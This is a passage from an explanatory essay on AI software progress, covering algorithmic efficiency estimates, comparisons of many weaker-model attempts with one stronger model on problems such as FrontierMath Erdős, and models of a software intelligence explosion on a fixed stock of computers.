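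Post-training explains part of MIRI's higher figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds a threefold gain each year. Multiplied by a threefold gain in training, that gives ninefold. Recent models may also score better because their developers tuned them to well-known tests, or because the questions had leaked into the training text. One critic, commenting on MIRI's post online, accepted 16- to 26-fold as reasonable, if slightly high, for the cost of reaching a test score, but thought it overstated real progress.

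Some newer models, called reasoning models, also do part of their computing after training, by writing out a long chain of steps before they answer. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would have, but each answer takes much more computing. If an estimate counts only training computing, the whole gain appears to come from software.

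A follower can also train a small model on a leader's answers. If a large model writes explanations for a million problems, a small model trained on them can get better results than it could have with ordinary text. The small model looks remarkably efficient only because the calculation leaves out the large model's computing. The same would be true of Stockfish's networks, which learned from positions that another program had evaluated. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues left out models trained this way when they measured efficiency.

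Better training text may have improved language models more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design with improvements in public collections of training text over five or six years. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers could start from copies of much of the internet and use a trained program to pick out the pages most likely to help. Patel and Han attribute most of the gain to the text, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

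Training text counts as software here because replacing it requires no new hardware. But a program that has to improve itself on one computer can't produce new facts about the world. It could select more carefully from the text it has, or write proofs and check them. After that, it would need outside information.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of computing in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods instead of comparing published models.

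They began with a small modern model and replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent. Most of the newer parts made less than a twofold difference. Going from the standard network of the early 2010s to the modern one, with every tested improvement included, reduced the computing power needed 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined saving was smaller because improvements often fix the same weakness. Even with generous allowances for better text and other changes they couldn't test, the total saving was less than 100-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold over the same period.

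To look for the missing gain, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM, the older kind of network, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, can look back at every earlier token directly. For both, the avoidable error (everything above the minimum, E) fell smoothly as training grew, by about 19% for the transformer and about 14% for the LSTM with each tenfold increase in computing.

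That small difference compounds, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. At the lowest level of performance compared, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. If the curves continue, the ratio would be about 77 at the scale of 2017's training runs and several hundred at the scale of 2023's.

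Another improvement that helps more at larger scale is a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. The computing needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with 100 times the budget can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of each. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended making the model about 29 times as large and using 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that both should grow about tenfold. The newer rule costs nothing to use and needs no new hardware. On a small budget it gives similar results to the older one, but by 2023 training runs were large enough that it reduced the computing needed 3.7-fold.

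Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in 2023 the transformer provided a 352-fold gain, the budget rule 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a scale where each doubling counts equally, the transformer and the budget rule account for 88% of the total. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better methods might have reduced the computing needed by only about 20-fold. Over the same decade, hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 32-fold.

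The experiments were tiny by industry standards. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The conclusions about 2023 come from extending the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger. If the true difference between the slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That calculation holds the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the tested range, and other methods give an even wider spread. Developers have also spent years learning to train large transformers but almost no time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more work. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for most of the gain to be independent of scale.

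Other research supports this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses networks that use only a few of their parts for each token, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as a constant twofold saving. One later study puts the saving at sevenfold for a training run of 10²² FLOP, and another at twentyfold for 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both studies find that the saving grows with computing. Some other methods help less as computing grows. Careful filtering of the training text helps a small model, but according to one paper, a developer with enough computing does best to leave everything in.

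Dependence on scale also makes any single rate of software progress hard to interpret. For example, developers might train the same kind of transformer each year, one twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and increase only the computing power. Although the software never changed, the transformer's efficiency would seem to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay constant relative to an ordinary transformer.

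### If computing stopped growing

Given these results, a company with a fixed set of computers would keep the gains it has already made, since a transformer on a large machine is still hundreds of times more efficient than an LSTM on the same machine. But that advantage would stop growing, and any further progress would have to come from new ideas.

Forethought works through the figures for 2017 to 2025 from an earlier version of the same research. With computing growing as it did, methods became about 21,400 times more efficient, which means efficiency doubled every 7 months. For someone limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, methods became only 155 times more efficient, a doubling every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so efficiency would have grown far more slowly in a period without a comparable invention.

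Those figures measure how well models predict text. To see what computing contributes to more practical abilities, several researchers use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2023 to the start of 2026, this length doubled about every 131 days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides that growth between software and computing with figures from Parker Whitfill and colleagues. They estimate that better methods multiplied the value of training computing by about 3.6 a year, while the computing itself grew 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is:

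ln 3.6 / (ln 3.6 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

If the computing power used for training stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285, or somewhere between roughly 185 and 420 given the uncertainty in the software estimate. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues reports a similar result for test scores. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 from software alone. At that pace, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken three and a half years instead of a little under two and a half.

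Both calculations assume that software would have improved just as fast without more computing. Forethought's comparison suggests that it would have improved about half as fast, at least at the small scale the comparison covers. Applied to METR's measure, that would stretch the doubling time to about 19 months. That would still be fast by the standards of most technologies. Systems would take a little under seven years to go from one-day tasks to month-long ones (about 20 working days).

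Past rates of progress could also be a poor guide to how fast software would improve if computing power stayed fixed. A method that cuts the computing needed for a huge training run a hundredfold may save almost nothing in a small one, or even do harm. A researcher who can only run small experiments would probably discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect a shortage of computing to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. How much this would slow AI systems doing the research depends on how many large experiments they need.

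Forethought also gives a reason to be more optimistic about software. If each level of computing makes a new set of improvements possible, today's scale may offer more improvements than people found at smaller scales, and researchers have had little time to look for them. A freeze at 10²⁷ FLOP would leave all of those to discover, and a freeze at 10³² FLOP might leave many more. The same evidence can therefore support either forecast, depending on whether someone thinks researchers have found nearly all of the methods available at a given scale or very few.

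Reasoning models may be trained by a method that became possible only at a certain scale. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In a hundred attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten gets about ten successes to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in ten million will almost certainly get none and learn nothing. Several studies find that small models gain less from this training and stop improving sooner. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, but says that nobody has measured this cleanly.

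### One model with two scores

A trained model does little by itself. Other software selects its input, keeps a record of what it has done and carries out the actions it outputs. Developers call this software a harness, and they can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model.

Ho and colleagues (2025) warn that test scores often depend heavily on the harness, the wording of the question and the computing a model uses while it answers. Suppose a model plays 100 unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out. It might win 60 with a simple harness that deletes the oldest notes when the record gets too long, and 95 with one that summarises those notes instead.

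The trained model is the same in both tests, so its parameters alone do not explain the difference. People who estimate the room for improvement from a model's test scores could easily miss such a gain, because it is possible even before anyone writes the right harness.

But the 35 extra wins would be a gain on fixed hardware only if both tests used the same total amount of computing. Writing summaries takes computing, and a harness that preserves more of the record may also let the model think longer or read more text before each move. If the second test used ten times the computing, some of the improvement could come from hardware, just as a chess program improves with more time.

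### A brain as a measure of headroom

None of this evidence shows how efficient training could eventually become. The human brain offers a rough comparison, because it can learn to do science. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the low end of the usual estimates, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 500 times as much.

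If a program could learn as efficiently as a brain does on this estimate, the computers that trained Grok 4 could have trained 500 such programs, or one with 500 times the experience. Software that improved threefold a year would close this 500-fold gap in less than six years, and at sixfold a year it would take three and a half. If software improved only as fast as the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, 2.6-fold over 11 years, it would take about 70 years.

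The brain estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. At the high estimate of 10¹⁹ operations a second, the brain would perform about 10²⁸ operations in 30 years. That is about 20 times more computing than Grok 4 used, so the comparison would show no headroom. At an intermediate estimate of 10¹⁷, the brain would have used about a fifth as much computing as Grok 4. Nobody knows which figure is right, so the comparison is compatible with anything from a large amount of headroom to none that we can detect.

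Even with a reliable figure, a person and a language model would be hard to compare, because they learn different things. Grok 4 can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no 30-year-old can do. So 500 might be too low for a program that learned all of this as efficiently as a brain learns a single profession. But the person also learned to walk, recognise faces and cook. Large models also train on many trillions of words, while someone who hears or reads 30,000 a day has met only about 330 million by the age of 30. This suggests that better software could learn far more from each word, though perhaps only by doing more computing per word.

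A large language model may already run on less computing than a human brain does, even if training it took far more than a person needs to learn. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10¹³ FLOP a second, a hundredth of the lowest common estimate for a brain.

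People who doubt the comparison often point out that a brain doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps a fair comparison should add the computing this took to the computing a person's brain does while learning. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biology, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history did around 10⁴¹ FLOP of computing. That is about 200 trillion times the computing used to train Grok 4.

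But a person's genes can't pass on much of what those animals learned. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A large language model's parameters take up hundreds of times as much space. So evolution must pass on mostly a good way of learning, plus some useful expectations about the world. A program with an equally good way of learning would not need to repeat evolution's search for one.

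The amount of computing evolution used therefore bears on how hard such software would be to find, not on how much computing it would need once found. Evolution also searched by keeping whichever animals happened to have more surviving young, while researchers can work out why a method fails and try something else. They might need only a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP, but even a trillionth of that would be 10²⁹ FLOP, or 200 times the computing used to train Grok 4.

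A brain's way of learning may also depend on its hardware. Each connection between nerve cells both stores and processes information, while a computer chip spends much of its time and energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic. A program that closely imitated the brain might therefore run very slowly on the chips that trained Grok 4, even if it performed fewer operations. In that case, the brain would be evidence of what different hardware could do rather than of how much software could still improve on existing machines.

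A brain also isn't necessarily close to the best that anything could do with its computing power. It has to run on about 20 watts, fit through a birth canal and grow from a single cell, while a program has none of these constraints. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's argument that humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent species possible would also put the limit somewhere beyond brain-like efficiency. The limit may also rise with more hardware. Forethought notes that a human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. If the extra size made new ways of thinking possible, the room for better software on a computer that does 10¹⁵ operations a second is a poor guide to the room on one a million times larger.

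## Many copies of a weaker model against one stronger model

The team that played Kasparov included grandmasters as well as beginners, so it is hard to tell what the average players added. Copies of a language model are all equally able, and researchers know what each one costs to run, so they can give a weaker model as many tries as a budget allows and compare the results with a stronger model's.

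Identical copies of a model can give different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely token near the start of an answer can lead one copy to a method that the others never try.

The simplest way to use the copies is to let each attempt the whole problem alone and have a checker pick out a correct answer. For a mathematical proof, the checker can be a program that verifies every step. If there is no checker, the copies can vote. They can also work as a team of agents, each doing part of the task and passing on its results.

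### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once. In one test, models tried to fix bugs in real software, with a limit of 250 attempts because each took many steps. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a freely available model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

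The weaker model could also cost less. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7% for $51.

A small model can beat a large one using the same amount of computing, but this depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The small model had higher coverage on school mathematics, competition mathematics and formal proofs at every computing budget. The large model was almost always better on programming contests.

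Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against attempts had much the same shape. If a small model needs ten times as many attempts as a large one to solve 20% of the problems, it also needs about ten times as many as the large one to solve 40%. One would expect this if the small model were just a slower version of the large one. But the eight models in the Pythia family, which had seen little computer code in training, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

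The mathematics results may overstate the weakest models' ability, because they count any attempt with the right final answer. One small Pythia model solved 0.27% of the competition problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many answers to such problems are small whole numbers, and 10,000 random guesses between 0 and 999 would almost certainly include the right one. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct solutions to school problems they read, but those solutions came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was far more capable than the small Pythia.

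### Choosing without a checker

High coverage is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. On the competition problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing one answer per problem by majority vote, by a second model trained to score answers, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the share of problems the best method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

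Voting stops helping because additional votes soon stop changing the most common answer. If one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, the wrong answer wins. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Identical copies are especially prone to it because they are biased toward the same mistakes.

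Even automatic checkers make mistakes. In the software test, 11.3% of the faults had checks that could pass a repair on one run and fail the same repair on another. In the programming contests, the checks rejected at least one correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues examined.

### Problems that more attempts do not reach

Extra attempts also help less and less. If every problem were equally hard, a fixed number of further attempts would halve the share still unsolved. Real sets of problems contain a few that the model almost never gets right, and these make up more and more of what is left. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the curves in this way, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for a wide range of problem sets. The unsolved share then falls as a power of the number of attempts:

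unsolved share ≈ c / k^α

Here k is the number of attempts, and c and α are constants that depend on the model and the problems. If α is 0.5, halving the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many attempts. A model that leaves 40% unsolved after 100 attempts leaves 20% after 400 and 10% after 1,600. If α is 0.25, halving the share takes sixteen times as many attempts.

The formula assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* allows for problems that the model cannot solve in any number of attempts. A model's low success rate, like an average person's, could mean that it has a small chance of solving each problem or no chance of solving most of them.

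Small experiments can't reliably tell these cases apart. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), if a model tries each problem a fixed number of times, even testing it on unlimited problems can't establish what share it would solve with more attempts. Any forecast for a million attempts per problem based on results from a hundred therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

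Epoch AI looked for those problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics questions. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes ten problems chosen at random from those GPT-5 had failed 32 times. GPT-5 failed each of them another 100 times, though even a thousand failures in a row wouldn't show that it had no chance of solving a problem.

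Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in the hardest part of the collection. All the weaker models that Epoch AI had tried before it had solved 13 between them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no model had solved before, but missed two of those 13.

Repeated runs made up the difference between two closely related models on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, which does more computing for each answer, solved 38% of them. Ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together also solved 38%, counting a problem as solved if any run got it right. A user without the answer key would still have had to work out which of the ten answers was correct.

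### Teams of agents

Agents that divide up a task can specialise and correct one another, which agents working separately cannot do. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with the same tools and instructions throughout.

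In most of the experiments a team had three working agents. In the loosest arrangement, they worked separately and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. In the others, the agents debated with each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. These are the average success rates:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
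| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial questions are easy to split among agents. One can read news about regulation, another a company's official filings, and another reports on its operations, before the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent followed leads one at a time and covered less material.

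In Minecraft, each action depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that every agent could already see. The agents then used much of their computing on messages.

On the finance questions, teams of weaker models beat stronger models working alone. Google's three models averaged 28% alone and 74% in teams with a coordinator. OpenAI's three models, which scored higher than Google's on general tests, averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in the same kind of team. The stronger models therefore kept a small lead when both groups worked in teams.

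Part of this gain may come from extra computing. Kim and colleagues write that teams and single agents had equal budgets, but they also report that teams with a coordinator had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per token. This implies that those teams used about three times as many tokens.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams seldom help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 later cases, but it is based on only six kinds of task. On office tasks, a single agent scored well above the threshold, and debate still improved results slightly. The statistical relationship behind the rule was also no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the similarity of results on the same task.

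Adding agents soon stopped helping much. In a test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. By the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, ten agents would take about 157 turns on a task that one agent finishes in seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for building websites: teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more.

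Mixing abilities didn't help much either. On web research, teams that combined strong and weak models under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. When mixed teams debated instead, they scored two points higher, mostly because of the stronger member.

None of these teams had the months or years that a human research group has, and nobody had trained the models to work together. Organising the agents better might therefore change the results considerably. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange something more compact than written messages, which would reduce the computing power that large teams need.

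### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The closest match to the question about an exceptional mathematician comes from unsolved problems. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of open questions. In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of these conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*, based on their difficulty and interest. Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a leading journal.

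The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This removes the difficulty of choosing among answers. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

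Two successes against none is weak evidence by itself. If Astra and Sol were equally good and two of their 136 attempts succeeded, both successes would be Astra's about a quarter of the time.

Repeated attempts make the difference much clearer. Besides the scored run, Epoch AI ran Astra five more times on one of the two problems and three more times on the other. Every one of these runs succeeded and cost less than $300. A cautious estimate from those eight runs puts Astra's chance of success at about 86% on the first problem and 80% on the second. An equally good model would fail both about 3% of the time. If failures were independent, the chance of four such models all failing both would be less than one in a million.

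The weaker models did worse on these problems, but many copies of them might still have succeeded. Suppose Sol had a 1% chance per attempt of solving the problem that Astra solved six times out of six. Sol would need 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, which would cost up to $20,700. Astra's solutions to the same problem cost about $160 each on average. If Sol's chance were one in a million, an even chance of solving it could cost up to about $200 million. Adamczewski and Bloom report only one attempt per problem for the weaker models, and a single failure is consistent with either rate.

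Extra attempts with Astra solved three more problems. It disproved one conjecture in two of four attempts, and proved two others in one of three attempts each. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the scored run cost roughly $20,000. The three extra solutions thus took about $200,000 of additional computing, although some of that went on solving the first two problems again. The problems seem to differ enormously in difficulty for Astra, as the power law would suggest, with a few that it solves every time and many that it may never solve.

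The budgets were not quite equal. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by leaving out a solution that cost $405. But Astra had planned its work around a display that showed the wrong remaining budget, and it might have done better or worse with the true figure.

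Writing proofs in Lean is also a separate skill from finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. One of the weaker models may have found the idea for a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

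Weaker models can sometimes repeat a stronger one's discovery. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. One result proved that non-sofic groups exist, a kind of infinite algebraic structure that mathematicians had long sought. A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, includes a report that two weaker models, Sol and Fable, had since proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions. But whoever asked them already knew that a proof existed and that an AI model could find it. Without that knowledge, many copies of a weaker model would have had to spread their attempts over every open problem.

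By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the 17 were problems that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's tests. Without knowing how many attempts or how much computing the new solutions took, nobody can tell whether they came from a better model or from running more copies of a model.

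### The cost of making the stronger model

The budget of $300 per problem covers only the computing a model does while working on the problem. Astra may have used much more computing in training than the models it beat. Its higher price per token may mean that it is larger, though a company can charge more for a better product whatever it costs to run.

Astra's advantage is all software to someone who has a fixed set of computers and a copy of the finished model, just as a modern Stockfish network is to the owner of an old computer. But some of that advantage may have come from the hardware the company used to train the model. We can't tell from the Erdős results how much came from better training methods and how much from more training.

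The training cost per task depends on how many tasks a model is used for. If a stronger model costs an extra $1 billion to train and is used for 100 million tasks, the extra training adds $10 to the cost of each. If it is used for only 68 problems, the training adds almost $15 million to each, and running many copies of a weaker model might be better value.

### Training on successful attempts

A weaker model's repeated attempts can also be used to train a stronger one. Reasoning models, for example, learn from their own attempts that pass a check, and a model that used to solve a certain kind of problem one time in a hundred may succeed half the time after this training. Its developers run the many attempts once, during training, and store the improvement in the model's parameters, so later users need only one or two attempts.

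In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google used a simple version of this method. They had a model write out its reasoning for each question, then trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When it failed, they also told it the answer and asked it to explain why that answer was right. After several rounds, it did about as well on a test of everyday knowledge as a model 30 times larger that had been trained only on the answers. The result shows how much a model can gain from its own selected work, though the test did not compare many copies of the smaller model with the larger one.

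If such training only compressed the work of many copies, the original model would still solve everything the trained one could, given enough attempts. Coverage tests this, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes it as the main measure of a language model's capacity to reason. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after training with checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. Training had made right answers more frequent on some problems but had made the model less likely to try the unusual approaches that other problems needed.

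Researchers at Nvidia got a different result the same year by training for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt. As with GPT-5's failures, the original might have solved these problems eventually, but not in a practical number of attempts.

A trained model can be far more useful than the many copies of a weaker model whose attempts trained it, even if it learns only things those copies could already do. Suppose a problem needs three separate ideas and a weak model has a 1% chance of finding each. It solves the problem once in a million attempts on average, and needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Suppose its developers instead train it on a million attempts at easier problems, with 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems that need only one idea. If this raises its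 chance of finding each idea to 50%, it will solve the hard problem in one of every eight attempts on average.

The million training attempts use more computing power than having the untrained copies solve one hard problem, even before counting the training itself. But the untrained copies would need another 693,000 attempts to solve the next hard problem, while the trained model would need about five. The saving depends on whether practice on easy problems helps with hard ones, and whether the hard ones can be solved by combining ideas that the weak model sometimes finds.

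The method also shares the weaknesses of running many copies. A team that can't tell which copies did good work can't use that work to train a better model. If the checker looks only at the final answer, training can reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

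## AI research automated on a fixed stock of computers

AI already improves AI software in some ways, such as when a model is trained on its own successful attempts. AI systems might eventually do the rest of the research too, from thinking of a new method to testing it and training the next model. If the next model works better or needs less computing power, the same computers can run more capable AI researchers, or more of them, which then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop kept accelerating progress without new hardware or more human researchers.

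Each improvement enlarges the workforce, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought gives an example of how progress can slow down even though the workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months.

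Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times, including the first, add up to eight months, so in theory software doubles infinitely many times in that period.

In the first case each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the second it needs one and a half times as many. The dividing line is twice as many, because the workforce also doubles. Eth and Davidson express this with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. To double software once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The research needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, and twice as many researchers do it, so:

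time for a doubling / time for the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2

Whenever r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress speeds up. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a slightly more general equation:

growth rate of software = c × A^(λ − β)

- A is the quality of the software, measured by how much research the computers can do with it.
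- c is a constant.
- λ is how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^λ.
- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard.

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, and r is λ divided by β. If β is 1, which is close to the average estimate that Chan and colleagues use, growth is proportional to A^(r − 1) and each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month:

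| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of each doubling in Forethought's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 months | 1.19 times |
| 1.07 | 0.95 times | 8 months | 0.96 times |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 months | 0.71 times |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but all ten still take only 20 months, so software could improve greatly even if progress doesn't accelerate. At r = 1.07, progress accelerates, but the ten doublings finish only two months sooner than they would at a steady pace.

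The last column assumes that extra researchers never duplicate one another's work. At r = 2, its figure is more plausible than a halving of the time, which would require twice as many researchers to make progress four times as fast.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human work by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. Forethought relies most on image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's central estimate for that field was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

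Forethought also makes a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the workforce grew by about 7% a year, judging by American figures for programming jobs and computer science degrees. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. Most of the figures cover only training efficiency and leave out post-training and new abilities, each of which might as much as double r. Adjusting for this gives a range for r of 1 to 4. But the stock of computers was growing throughout the period, and holding it fixed lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. The range therefore includes both a feedback loop that dies out and one that accelerates sharply.

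Newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the average of these values, each doubling after full automation would take 76% as long as the last. From a starting pace of one doubling every four and a half months, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

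Their average value of λ is 1.40, however, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume that the speed would less than double, because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The calculation also requires nine doublings, which make software about 500 times better. If software on those machines could become only a hundred times better than at the start, progress could never become more than about six times faster.

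Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This misses unpublished work inside companies and useful ideas from neighbouring fields, so their estimates could be too high or too low. The growth of computing is a more serious problem. If bigger machines produced some of the progress that these studies credit to researchers, r on fixed machines is lower than the studies suggest.

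### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched experts at today's running costs, OpenAI alone would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Any number of AI researchers would still have to share the same computers for their experiments.

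Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. Using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they looked at how each company changed its mix of computing and staff as prices changed. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company uses 2.6% more of it per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2.6. A value above 1 means either can largely replace the other, and a value near zero means a company needs both in fixed proportions.

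Two models of research lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, research depends on the total amount of computing, and the elasticity is 2.58. In the second, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

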